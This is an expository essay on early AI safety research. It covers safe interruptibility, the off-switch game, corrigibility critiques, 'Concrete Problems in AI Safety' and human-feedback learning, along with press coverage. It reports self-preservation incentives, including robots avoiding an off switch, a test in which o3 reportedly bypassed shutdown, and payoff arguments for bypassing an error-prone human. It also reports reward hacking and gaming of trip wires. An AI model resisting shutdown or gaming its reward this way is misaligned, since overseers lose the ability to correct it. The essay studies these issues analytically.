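Suppose a person stops the robot in state s′. Sarsa learns from the forced stop as if it were the robot's next action, so going to s′ looks worse. Q-learning uses the best action available in s′, even if the robot didn't get to take it. Interruptions can slow its learning, but they don't change the values it eventually learns. Orseau and Armstrong fixed this problem in Sarsa by making it use the action the robot would have chosen instead of the forced one.

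They gave an example of what goes wrong otherwise. A robot can collect a reward of 0.9 per step in a place where nobody interrupts it, or 1 per step in a place where people can. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, the first place is worth 1.8 in total and the second is worth 2. But when interruptions succeed at least half the time, the second place is worth less than 1.75, so a robot that takes interruptions into account chooses the first.

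The proofs describe what happens in the limit, after the robot has tried every action in every situation infinitely often. A robot that always obeyed the button in some situation would never find out what else it could do there, so it must sometimes ignore the button while it is learning. The chance of obeying rises towards certainty, but slowly. On one schedule that the researchers proved sufficient (with its constant set to 1), the robot ignores one press in ten in a situation it has visited 100 times, and one in a hundred after 10,000 visits. The researchers left open whether the chance could rise faster. If the robot has finished learning before anyone needs the button, it no longer has to ignore any presses.

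The paper sets a larger condition near its start, where it poses its problem "given that the human operator has designed a correct reward function". Bostrom's paperclip machine has the wrong reward function. Safe interruptibility might let people pause it, but afterwards it would go back to making paperclips. The paper also said it was unclear whether all learning algorithms could easily be made safely interruptible, and it offered no method for scheduled interruptions that people would want the robot to prepare for, such as a shutdown at 2 a.m. every night.

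They wrote that some people feared a superintelligent machine would resist shutdown, and "as a counter-example" they proved that even an ideal learner, too powerful for any real computer to run, could be made safely interruptible. The proof shows that a highly intelligent machine can be indifferent to interruption, but not that a machine built in some other way would be. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, called the paper groundbreaking but described its subject as one part of corrigibility, the broader problem of building an advanced machine that lets its makers correct their mistakes.

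### The headlines of June 2016

The researchers themselves used the phrase "big red button" in their abstract, which MIRI (2016) reprinted on 1 June when it announced the paper. Reporters added the term "kill switch", which was misleading because the warehouse robot goes back to work once it is dry.

A press release from the Future of Humanity Institute, Armstrong's employer, gave modest examples, such as engineers who train a Mars rover on Earth and keep carrying it back to its starting place, but don't want it to expect this on Mars. Armstrong said the idea had "applications for many current agents", and Orseau called the collaboration "one of the first steps toward AI Safety research". But the release also stated that the method "ensures" that machines do not learn about interruptions or take steps to avoid them. It did not mention the correct reward function or the button presses that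 a learning robot has to ignore. The University of Oxford's own article, by Pickles, used the present tense in its headline, *How Oxford and Google DeepMind are making artificial intelligence safer*.

Reporters started from this material, and some kept much of it. An early Business Insider story about interrupting AI, *Google has developed a 'big red button'...*, reported that Q-learning was already safe, that Sarsa needed a modification, and that the researchers weren't sure about other algorithms. Its reporter had been unable to interview the researchers.

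Most of the coverage was bolder. TIME's *Google Is Building a Big Red Button to Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, reprinted from a gadget site, said "Elon Musk doesn't need to be worried anymore". It also wrongly said that the key was to tweak the machine's reward function. Armstrong had earlier proposed something similar, extra rewards to compensate for an interruption, but the new paper left the rewards unchanged. Newsweek described Bostrom's fear of a machine that nobody can switch off and said that, "according to Google", the way to prevent it was a big red button, which "could one day save the world". TechRadar's *Don't panic* called it "comforting" that people would be able to turn off superintelligent systems "no matter how big their egos get", though it mentioned the problem with scheduled interruptions.

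Other outlets made similar promises:

- ITPro's *Google's big red button should stop AI becoming too powerful* described a bid to stop robots dominating humanity.
- Myers (2016), in *Now scientists are building a 'kill switch' for Artificial Intelligence*, brought the story to the World Economic Forum's website.
- TechCentral.ie's *Google DeepMind's kill switch research may ease AI fears* (2016) was more careful, with "may" in the headline and an analyst who hoped that scientists would use their brainpower to protect people.
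- eWeek's *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems* (2016) gave the aim as ensuring that hyper-intelligent systems would "never" be capable of blocking an interruption.

In 2015 the press turned a mild open letter into a warning of a robot uprising. Coverage of the off switch used the same films and Musk quotations to introduce a remedy. A button that stops the Sarsa algorithm from learning about rain would hardly have been news without the threat of an apocalypse. Orseau and Armstrong had claimed progress on one part of the problem, but TIME told its readers that they could stop worrying. Although MIRI wanted attention for this research, it told its newsletter readers that the coverage was "often hyperbolic".

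### Why an uncertain machine would defer

Safe interruptibility makes a learner disregard interruptions, while *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a machine a reason to accept them. The paper applies the assistance game to a robot that is considering some action. The robot can act at once, bypassing its off switch, or switch itself off, or tell a person what it proposes and wait for her to either allow the action or switch it off. It is designed to do whatever is best for her but doesn't know how much she would value the action.

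Suppose it thinks the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that she knows which.

| The robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a faultless person | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is best because the person stops only the bad actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that a robot never loses by deferring to a person who always chooses what is best for her, and that it strictly gains whenever it is uncertain whether the action would be good or bad for her. The robot doesn't need to be built to obey, because her decision gives it useful information about whether to act.

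People make mistakes, however. If she errs with probability p, she allows a good action with probability 1 − p and a bad one with probability p, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.4 × 10 × p = 6 − 10p

Deferring is worth more than acting at once, which is worth 2, only if p, the probability that the person is wrong, is below 0.4. If she is wrong half the time, deferring is worth 1, and the robot does better to bypass her.

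A robot that is certain of its objective gains nothing by deferring to a human. If it is sure an action is worth +10, acting yields 10, while deferring yields 10 × (1 − p), where p is the chance that she wrongly stops it. Deferring is therefore worse unless she never makes that mistake. If the robot is sure the action is worth −10, it can switch itself off without asking. The coffee-fetching robot in Russell's TED talk has this kind of certainty.

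Most real machines would fall in between. With the same payoffs, a robot that is 95% sure the action is good expects 9 from acting and 9.5 − 10p from deferring, so it defers only if her error rate, p, is below 5%. Whatever its confidence, a robot with these payoffs defers only if her error rate is lower than its own chance of being wrong. It therefore has less reason to leave its off switch enabled as it gets better at judging what she wants.

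This can be the right outcome. The researchers gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. They also derived a formula for a robot whose beliefs follow a bell curve with average μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring is

Δ = σ² × (how closely her choices follow the action's value) − |μ| × (the chance that she overrules the robot)

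The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and the person's competence. The second is what the robot would lose if a random event, such as a lightning strike, triggered the switch. Their formula assumes that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) called such assumptions typically unrealistic and worked out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, finding that it depends on just five statistics.

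Designers can't solve the problem by making every robot as unsure as possible. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but one that is too unsure is of little use, and in the team's simulations this loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from. The team named other limits too. Their game lasts one round, and the person is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable its switch, gather information from them, and then decide. The game also has no penalty for asking. In the example above, consulting a faultless person is worth 4 more than acting alone, so the robot wouldn't wait for her answer if doing so lost more than 4.

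### Robots with self-doubt

The press covered the off-switch game in June 2017, after Hadfield-Menell spoke to New Scientist. He used Facebook's news feed as an example. According to Gizmodo, he thought an algorithm designed to seek human oversight would be better at identifying fake news. ZME Science quoted him as saying that if Facebook had thought this way, it might have avoided "such a problem with fake news".

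This went well beyond the theorem. The robot in the game exists to serve the person it asks, whereas a news feed that maximises clicks does what its company built it to do. Facebook would also have to pay people to check an enormous number of posts, and they would have to be good at it. The illustration was still sensible enough, since it concerned an existing product and a familiar kind of failure.

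The headlines attributed feelings to robots. BGR's *Messing With Robots' Self-Confidence Could Prevent The AI Apocalypse* credited the team with "built-in anxiety". Templeton's *Like Humans, Insecure Robots Are Easier to Control* had a subheading about overconfident robots that "deactivated their own off-switches", though the study used equations and simulations, not robots. But several reports kept the central trade-off. Templeton wrote that robots should trust people's observations over their own "at least, most of the time", and TechRadar's *Self-doubting robots could integrate more easily into society* said the big question was how much self-doubt to add.

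Under the theorem, an uncertain robot will let a person switch it off only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot and the robot is correct about how uncertain it should be. The person's competence mattered most in the mathematics, but it was also the easiest thing to lose in a talk or headline, where the result could be shortened to "An uncertain robot will let you switch it off."

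### When the doubt itself is wrong

The following year, Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Russell studied both conditions with Smitha Milli, also at Berkeley, in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017). In their model, a person gives a robot a series of orders, and the robot learns from them what she wants. They proved that if she sometimes gives bad orders, the best possible robot sometimes disobeys, and gets her more of what she wants than a blindly obedient one would. Over time it comes to follow her orders only when they are the best ones.

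The proof assumes that the robot has the right model of the person. Milli and colleagues thought it "almost certain" that real models of human preferences would be wrong somewhere. They found that a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about obeys too little, and may do worse than one that always obeys. A robot whose model includes irrelevant factors obeys more than it needs to. They recommended building robots that err on the side of obedience for the time being. They also proposed a test in which the robot starts by obeying every order and checks whether its model would have predicted those orders. If the model fails the test, the robot keeps obeying.

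In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, a paper supported by MIRI, Carey (2017) considered a cruder mistake. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 to a person and a risky one worth either 2 or −50 to her, with equal probability. She knows which, but the robot doesn't. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus instead of a minus, which makes the robot count the −50 as +54. A robot with this bug is still uncertain about her preferences, as the theory requires. But it expects at least 2 from the risky action whatever she wants, so no order from her, including an order to shut down, can change its choice. The bug coincides with the −50 outcome 5% of the time, which amounts to an average loss of 2.5 per game, more than the most she can gain from one.

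An off switch is supposed to help in cases like this, when something has gone wrong that the designers did not foresee. Carey found that programming the robot to obey every shutdown order, regardless of its calculations, made the game worth playing again, with an average value of 0.9. But when the faulty robot could avoid situations in which the button worked, it did. Two attempted fixes also had problems. A large reward for shutting down made even a robot without the fault shut down. A reward exactly equal to what the robot would otherwise have received worked if avoiding the button left the robot worse off, but failed if avoiding it brought the slightest benefit.

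Carey also had an answer to Milli's test, a hypothetical case in which the software confuses shutting down with carrying on. When the person orders a shutdown, the robot registers the action it expected, concludes that its model is perfect, and carries on.

Carey recommended a small, simple shutdown module that engineers could verify by itself, in a machine with no incentive to remove it. He thought it "quite feasible" to describe such a machine within the theory of assistance games, though he didn't do so. His disagreement with the Berkeley researchers was therefore narrower than his title suggests. They had already written that an overconfident machine would be hard to correct, and had named wrong models as a subject for future work. Carey argued that nobody should rely on uncertainty in place of a working shutdown button, because uncertainty fails when the rest of the program does. *AI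 Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, accepted this objection and still listed corrigibility as a research direction.

### The off switch in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, The Week's *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?* reported that OpenAI's o3 model had bypassed a shutdown request during a test because this allowed it to achieve its other goals. The coffee robot resists shutdown for the same reason. The test result does not contradict either theorem, because OpenAI had not built o3 as a Q-learner whose makers override its actions, or as a player in an assistance game. But anyone who remembered the headlines of 2016 could reasonably have expected a working shutdown button by 2025.

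Researchers still use the off-switch game as a model and keep removing its assumptions. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) deals with players who cannot see everything relevant. If the person in the worked example knew only the odds, 0.6 to 0.4, her best choice would be to allow every action. Deferring to her would then be worth 2, the same as acting without her, even though she makes no reasoning errors.

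*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) traces incorrigibility to the way the machine learns. When the same action is best for two different goals, watching a perfectly rational person take it can never make the machine certain which goal she has. An owner who wants tea and one who wants coffee both start by boiling water, so a robot that began with even odds still has even odds after watching. The proposed solution is for the person to choose actions that teach the robot her goal, and for the robot to interpret them as teaching, as in the earlier example of the staples and paperclips. This removes some of the robot's uncertainty, but the person now has to be a good teacher as well as a good judge.

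## "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the language of accidents

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) came out three weeks after MIRI announced the big red button paper, and the press received it far more calmly. It described five kinds of failure that researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, could start experimenting on at once. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. The other three authors came from Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI, a research institute that Musk had co-founded. The group used the word "accident", familiar from roads and factories, for what it wanted to prevent.

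### Five ways for a cleaning robot to go wrong

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defined an accident as a case in which a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only loosely, and the system built for it does something harmful that the designer did not expect. It treated deliberate misuse, such as a criminal training a program to break into computers, as a separate problem.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorted its five problems by where the design goes wrong and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

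| Where the design goes wrong | Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The objective is wrong | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is faster |
| The objective is wrong | Reward hacking | Cover a mess so that it can't see it |
| The objective is right but expensive to check | Scalable oversight | Throw away somebody's phone because it can't ask about every object |
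| The objective is right but the learning goes wrong | Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical outlet |
| The objective is right but the learning goes wrong | Robustness to distributional shift | Use harsh factory chemicals in an office |

If a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, damaging anything else in the room does not lower its reward. The designer can add a penalty for breaking a vase, but the robot could also damage the walls, the sockets or something nobody thought of. Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for a general penalty on side effects. The simplest version penalises any change from the room's starting state, but a robot with this penalty would also resist changes made by people. A better version compares the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing. However, "doing nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops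 acting while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considered penalising "empowerment", a measure of how precisely an agent's actions control what happens next. A button that cuts off electricity to a million homes scores only one bit on this measure, because the robot can either press it or not. A robot penalised for empowerment might also smash the vase now to remove the option of smashing it later.

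In reward hacking, a system earns reward in a way its designer didn't intend, as when a robot vacuum cleaner dumps out its dirt to collect it again. Amodei and colleagues traced many cases to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being good once people use it as a target. For example, a robot that cleans well uses a lot of bleach, but if its designer rewards it for using bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain. They thought a full solution would be very difficult, but they suggested "trip wires", weaknesses that designers plant so that they can stop a system that exploits one.

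Scalable oversight is the problem of training a system when its true objective takes too long to evaluate every time. For an office-cleaning robot, that objective might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for several hours. The robot has to rely on signals that are quicker to check, like visible dirt. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed experiments in which a system receives its true reward in only 10% of its attempts and has to learn which quicker signals predict it. Hiding a mess under the rug would make the user's first impression a worse predictor of the careful inspection, so a robot that still had to pass the inspection would have reason not to do it.

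Other researchers had already studied safe exploration at length. A robot helicopter learning to fly, for example, can have a fixed rule that makes it climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Such rules work if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, which is unlikely for a system running a power grid.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows the difficulty with distributional shift. Suppose the factory where the robot trained was 90% concrete and 10% carpet, and the office is the reverse. The robot damages 1% of the concrete it cleans and 30% of the carpet. Its error rate is

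- in the factory: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%
- in the office: 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 30% = 27.1%

The designers can predict the second figure before the robot starts cleaning the office. They weight each training example by p\*(x)/p<sub>0</sub>(x), the floor type's frequency in the office divided by its frequency in the factory. Carpet gets a weight of 9 and concrete about 0.11. But this assumes that office carpet reacts to the chemicals as factory carpet did, and nobody can check that without results from the office. The method also fails for anything the factory never contained, such as a pet, which the robot might try to wash with soap. Amodei and colleagues wanted systems that could at least recognise when conditions were unfamiliar. Some of these researchers had built speech recognisers that made confident mistakes on noisy recordings.

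### Where superintelligence went

Amodei and colleagues mentioned superintelligence in their introduction as an example of the "extreme scenarios" that had dominated public discussion. They wrote that people could discuss accidents productively without invoking these scenarios, which could lead to needless speculation. Near the end, they described a "futurist community" that included Bostrom's institute and MIRI, and said their own approach was likely to be useful against both short- and long-term risks. In their conclusion, they called small accidents "a very concrete threat". They considered the risk of "larger accidents" harder to gauge, but thought it prudent to prepare for them.

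"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" did not mention human extinction, estimate the chance of a disaster or explain how a robot's mistake with a vase might grow into one. It noted that other people worried about superintelligence, but did not say whether its six authors did.

Some of the worry about long-term risk remains in the paper's technical discussion. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" notes that when a person supplies the reward, a system could have an incentive "to coerce or harm them in order to get reward". It lists assistance games as one approach to side effects, but adds that practical versions are a long way off. The acknowledgements thank several people concerned with long-term risk, including Daniel Dewey, and record that a Future of Life Institute grant supported Paul Christiano's work.

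"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" claims that the problem is real and that researchers can work on it now, which are the first two of the three claims that "solvable engineering problem" can include. It offers very little reassurance, since it calls its ideas for fixing wrong objectives preliminary and points out how several of them could fail.

### A middle way

Announcing the paper on Google's research blog, Olah (2016) wrote in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and that it was time to develop "practical approaches for engineering AI systems that operate safely and reliably". The post was blunter than the paper, in which Amodei and colleagues had said that talk of extreme scenarios *can* become too speculative and had described what the futurists studied. Olah omitted that description but kept the time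 scale, calling the five problems "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems".

OpenAI's announcement, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), came closer to the language of alignment. In it, Christiano and Greg Brockman explained that preventing accidents meant "ensuring that AI systems do what people actually want them to do". Under that definition, Bostrom's paperclip machine would also count as an accident. They also admitted that many machine-learning researchers had wondered how much safety research anyone could do yet.

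MIT Technology Review reported that Google was trying to "carve out a middle way" between fear of intelligent machines and the view that such fears were harming the field. It quoted Oren Etzioni, who had signed the 2015 letter while dismissing fears of machine intelligence. Etzioni had found earlier discussions too vague for engineers to use and welcomed the new paper as "the right people asking the right questions", but added, "As for the right answers—time will tell." This is a fair account of a research agenda, with no promise that Google had made AI safe. The off-switch coverage three weeks earlier was strikingly different, although Google was behind both papers and the coverage of both used the same Musk quotation about demons.

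People who worried about advanced AI were just as pleased. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, told the Future of Life Institute's readers that the problems mattered for both near-term and long-term safety, "from cleaning robots to higher-stakes applications". Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy recommended the paper to anyone who wanted a sense of how tractable the risks from advanced AI were. Karnofsky (2016), in a post also called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, disclosed that four of the six authors were friends and technical advisers of the organisation. Open Philanthropy already used the phrase "accident risks" for some of the dangers it feared from advanced AI, so its staff could take "accident" to include catastrophes even if a Google engineer thought only of a robot knocking over a vase.

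### What Amodei told Seth Baum

By August, Amodei had moved to OpenAI. He discussed the paper on a Future of Life Institute podcast (*Transcript*; Conn, 2016) with Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank.

Amodei said it was very important that researchers "for now" keep to the kinds of systems people had already built. He had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking. But he valued what he called the empirical feedback loop, in which a researcher guesses that a system has a problem, tests it, finds that the guess was only partly right, and tries again. This requires a system that already exists. His examples included speech recognisers that failed on accents and Google's photo software, which had labelled Black people as gorillas. He attributed the labelling error partly to training data that showed mostly white people, and said the software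 should have detected that the images were unfamiliar.

His view of long-term risk was much closer to Bostrom's than the blog post suggested. If a system more powerful than humans had side effects or hacked its reward, he said, "that's how you get to some of the scenarios that Bostrom is describing". He thought people might face such scenarios eventually and was glad somebody was thinking about them. He called his disagreement with the long-term researchers "more tactical". He also said AI was nowhere near matching the range of human behaviour.

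Amodei was not a sceptic about extreme risk, though someone who heard only his advice about method might think so. The two positions are compatible, but connecting them requires assuming that studying weak systems teaches researchers something about powerful ones. Amodei presented this as a hope. He had no results to support it yet, and said that he and his co-authors planned to follow the agenda with work on real systems.

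### Why machine-learning researchers liked it

Amodei told Baum that the reaction had been more positive than he expected. He repeated Etzioni's line about the right people and the right questions but left out the part about the answers. He thought sceptics like Etzioni had mostly objected to vagueness, and that the paper had given them problems on which they could "actually sit down and write a paper".

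"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also appealed to researchers because its problems were worth solving whatever happened with superintelligence. A speech recogniser, for example, would work better if it could detect when it was unsure. Amodei and colleagues also argued that wrong objectives have general causes and are not simply the result of individual designers' incompetence, which made the subject respectable as research and avoided insulting their colleagues. The paper also allowed researchers to call work they were already doing safety research. At a series of White House meetings that summer, Conn had noticed that researchers would insist on discussing only short-term issues, and then describe their own work on control, transparency and bias.

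Many machine-learning researchers were already receptive to work on AI risk. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* cites a 2016 survey of people who had published at a leading machine-learning conference, in which 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising the risks of AI and 12% wanted less. Respondents' median estimate of the probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%.

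Amodei and Olah, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", later helped found the AI company Anthropic, which published a conversation among its founders. In it, Jared Kaplan, a physicist, recalled that the "AI winter", a period when money and interest had declined, had left AI researchers reluctant to voice ambitious ideas. Caring about safety required believing that AI could become very powerful, which sounded ambitious. Another speaker, evidently Olah, called the paper "almost a kind of political project". He said the aim was to collect problems that people already agreed were reasonable and to find credible authors at several institutions. He had spoken to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it.

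Entman noted that framing is often unconscious, but the paper's framing was at least partly deliberate. Amodei stated his views openly on the podcast, so the deliberate framing doesn't mean the authors hid theirs, though critics of the field later made that charge.

Four years later Andrew Critch of CHAI and David Krueger of Mila, a research institute in Montreal, wrote in *ARCHES* that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. They suggested four reasons:

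- Human survival involves so many people, present and future, that it is a difficult goal for any single researcher.
- Computer scientists had no habit of writing about the harm their work might do.
- Most relevant work also helps with smaller problems, so researchers explain it by those uses "for the sake of concreteness".
- The idea first became popular as science fiction, and sensational press coverage put some academics off.

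They cited the 2016 paper for the third reason, which they considered "a feature, not a bug", because it let people with different concerns work together. These are informed guesses by two people in the field, not findings, but they fit what Amodei and Kaplan said about the mood of the time. They also suggest a cycle in which frightening headlines lead researchers to write about cleaning robots and leave the subject of extinction to headline writers.

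### Does the work carry over?

The argument for applying research on present-day accidents to more powerful systems is that their accidents would have the same causes. Amodei and colleagues expected three trends to make accidents more of a concern: the growing use of reinforcement learning, more complex systems and environments, and greater autonomy. If they were right, a powerful system would fail for the same reasons as a weak one and do more damage. MIRI began a project on a similar assumption. In a 2016 talk, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, MIRI called it "plausible" that future general AI would share many qualities with present-day machine learning.

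However, problems with the same cause may need different remedies. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" points out that several of its remedies become less effective as the system becomes more capable. A capable system might recognize a trip wire and avoid it while doing less obvious harm. A program that checks another program's reward has to be more powerful than the program it checks. A person who approves risky experiments may be too slow. The paper also notes that companies can usually correct reward hacking in simple systems as it arises. For instance, if an advertising system gets stuck promoting the wrong ads, the company loses some revenue and replaces the system.

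Amodei's feedback loop depends on failures like this one. Researchers learn from a failure if they notice it and can still fix the system. In Bostrom's scenarios they can't learn this way, because the machine conceals the problem or prevents the repair. Experiments on weak systems can therefore teach researchers a great deal about the causes of accidents without giving them practice in handling the most important kind.

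The meaning of "scalable oversight" has changed since 2016, when the problem was that checking a system's work took too long. In *What Is AI Safety?*, a philosophical paper about the field's boundaries, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe it as the supervision of systems that know more or can do more than their supervisors, who may be unable to judge the work however long they take. Researchers test their methods by "sandwiching". They choose a task on which the system is better than the supervisor but worse than an expert, and the expert then marks the result. They hope methods that pass will also work where no expert exists. This is the same hope Amodei had, applied to more capable systems.

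Harding and Kirk-Giannini use the term "auxiliary premise" for the claim that an experiment on a present system bears on future systems. Two teams could run the same experiment, and only one might make this claim. The experiment would be equally good in both papers, but the claim would need its own support. Its plausibility varies by case. For example, a method for overseeing a system that produces only text might not work on a system that does something else.

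Critch and Krueger were more worried about what happens if the premise is false. They wrote in *ARCHES* that techniques which work now but fail on more powerful systems "could yield a false sense of security". A successful experiment might therefore leave people less safe if they later relied on its result without checking that it still held.

The founders' own assessments are mixed. In the Anthropic conversation, the speaker who called the paper a political project said that its list of problems "hasn't held up that well" and that they were "not really the right problems", though he still thought the paper was important as a way of building consensus. His criticism is notable because the paper's selling point was its concreteness, but he didn't say which problems were wrong, so it doesn't show how much of the resulting research remained useful. Another founder said in the same conversation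 that much of the earlier safety work was really important, but that only recent developments were giving researchers "a glimmer" of the risks from very advanced systems.

### The car, the driver and the company

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, then at New York University's AI Now Institute, made the opposite criticism, that the paper was too far removed from accidents that had already happened. Their workshop paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), whose references stop at 2020, compared three of the five problems with real cases.

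For safe exploration, they used the example of self-driving cars, which collect data on public roads and so experiment around people who never agreed to take part. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Press reports focused on the software, which had failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. But Uber expected test software to make mistakes and had put an operator in the car to watch for them. The operator was looking at a phone. Managers had a way to check on operators but rarely used it. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

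Two years earlier, a Tesla on Autopilot had hit a truck in Florida because it could not tell the truck's white side from the sky. The driver could have taken over at any moment but did not. Raji and Dobbe call this ability "safe interruptibility". They use the term more loosely than Orseau and Armstrong do, but their point holds for any off switch. Investigators named over-reliance on automation as a cause and found that Tesla's monitoring of the driver's hands on the wheel did not keep the driver engaged.

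Raji and Dobbe's example for scalable oversight was a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson, on which a Texas hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law blocked access to patient records, so Watson learned from guidelines and journal articles instead. Regulators then approved a promising drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The project ended before any doctor relied on the tool to treat actual patients. Raji and Dobbe suggest that some jobs don't suit machine learning, a possibility that is easy to overlook when researchers are asking how to improve the objective.

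Their discussion of side effects is more fundamental, because it challenges the definition of an accident. Subscribers sued Netflix over private viewing records exposed in a contest to improve its recommendations. Companies sometimes know that a product harms people with less power and go ahead anyway. Other harms occur before a system makes any decision, such as those to the badly paid workers who label disturbing images for its training data. If only unintended harm counts as an accident, much of this falls outside the subject.

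Amodei and colleagues had named privacy, fairness and policy as important problems for others to work on, and had written that their real concern was harm to other people's interests. They never claimed that better algorithms would replace testing. Raji and Dobbe's three hand-picked problems, with a few cases each, also can't show how often institutions, rather than algorithms, are to blame. But Raji and Dobbe are right that every remedy in the 2016 paper changes the machine or its training, and none of those remedies would have made Uber's managers check on their operators.

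### Safety engineering

The word "accident" suggests a comparison with aviation or bridge building, where engineers have prevented disasters for generations. Safety engineers identify the ways a system can cause harm, estimate how likely each is, and recommend how to reduce the total risk. They study the machine together with the people and organisations around it. By that standard, the 2016 paper covers only part of this work, and Raji and Dobbe were asking for more safety engineering. Dobbe (2025) made a similar case in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a reply to the International AI Safety Report.

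Harding and Kirk-Giannini agree that the model fits much of AI safety, such as work on reward hacking, which identifies a hazard. But they object to defining the whole field by it. That definition would exclude proposals to license the largest AI systems and Bostrom's argument that most goals give a machine reasons to resist shutdown, since he reached it without any engineering method. It would also let a company boast of its commitment to safety while ignoring anything its engineers couldn't test. And traditional safety engineers have never had to deal with a machine that pursues its own goals.

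They propose instead that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, from biased hiring to catastrophe. They quote the 2016 definition of an accident as an early example of this broad view, though the word "unintended" makes it narrower than theirs. They expect their definition to reduce harm more effectively, because funders and policymakers would judge each project on its merits. That assumes people can compare the merits of, say, preventing biased hiring and preventing extinction, which is much of what the two camps disagree about. Their practical advice is easier to accept. They say AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and researchers on both kinds of harm should publish in the same places.

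## Learning from human feedback, from backflips to chatbots

Amodei had told Seth Baum that work on real systems would follow "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The best-known result, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), appeared in June 2017, ten months after he said this. The researchers taught a simulated robot to do backflips by repeatedly showing a person two short clips of its movements and asking which was better. Amodei was one of the six authors, three from OpenAI and three from DeepMind.

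A few weeks later, Amodei told the blogger jefftk (2017), in *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, that people could do safety research like any other machine-learning research. The backflip method fits this description well. Researchers now call it reinforcement learning from human feedback, and within six years it was a standard step in training chatbots.

### How a choice between two clips becomes a reward

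A designer who wants a robot to scramble an egg can't easily write a reward function for it, because the function has to work from the robot's sensor readings. Inverse reinforcement learning needs somebody to demonstrate the task, which is difficult if the robot has many joints and isn't shaped like a person. But people can often recognise a good attempt. A person would need hundreds or thousands of hours to score everything the robot does, so Christiano and colleagues trained a second neural network, the reward predictor, to do the scoring instead.

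Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent, the system that is learning the task, acts and adjusts its behaviour to earn as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The software shows a person two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long. She picks the better one, calls it a tie or says she can't tell.
3. The reward predictor adjusts its estimates to fit her choices so far.

The predictor gives a number to each moment in a clip, and these add up to a total for the clip. If the totals for two clips are R<sub>1</sub> and R<sub>2</sub>, the predicted probability that she prefers the first is

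P = e<sup>R<sub>1</sub></sup> / (e<sup>R<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>R<sub>2</sub></sup>)

where e is about 2.72. For totals of 2 and 1, this is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73. Totals of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73, because only the difference matters. Chess ratings work in the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often the stronger one wins.

The predictor then learns from her answer. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the clip she chose, so it is 0.31 if she picks the first clip and 1.31 if she picks the second. A less probable answer therefore changes the estimates more. The researchers assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This lowers 0.73 to 0.71 and caps the predicted probability that a person will choose the better clip at 95%, however large the difference between the clips.

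Armstrong and Mindermann pointed out the same year that behaviour alone is not enough to separate a person's preferences from her mistakes. The formula separates them by assuming that mistakes are random slips, which are more common when two clips are nearly equal in quality. If a person misjudges something in the same way every time, the predictor will learn her mistake as one of her preferences.

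To save the evaluator's time, the researchers trained three predictors on different samples of the answers and mostly asked about clips on which the three disagreed. They called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it made the results worse. They also described their method as a special case of the assistance game in which the person can only state preferences. But the agent maximises the average of the three predictions regardless of how much they disagree, so it lacks the uncertainty that gives the robot in the off-switch game a reason to defer.

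### What the agents learned

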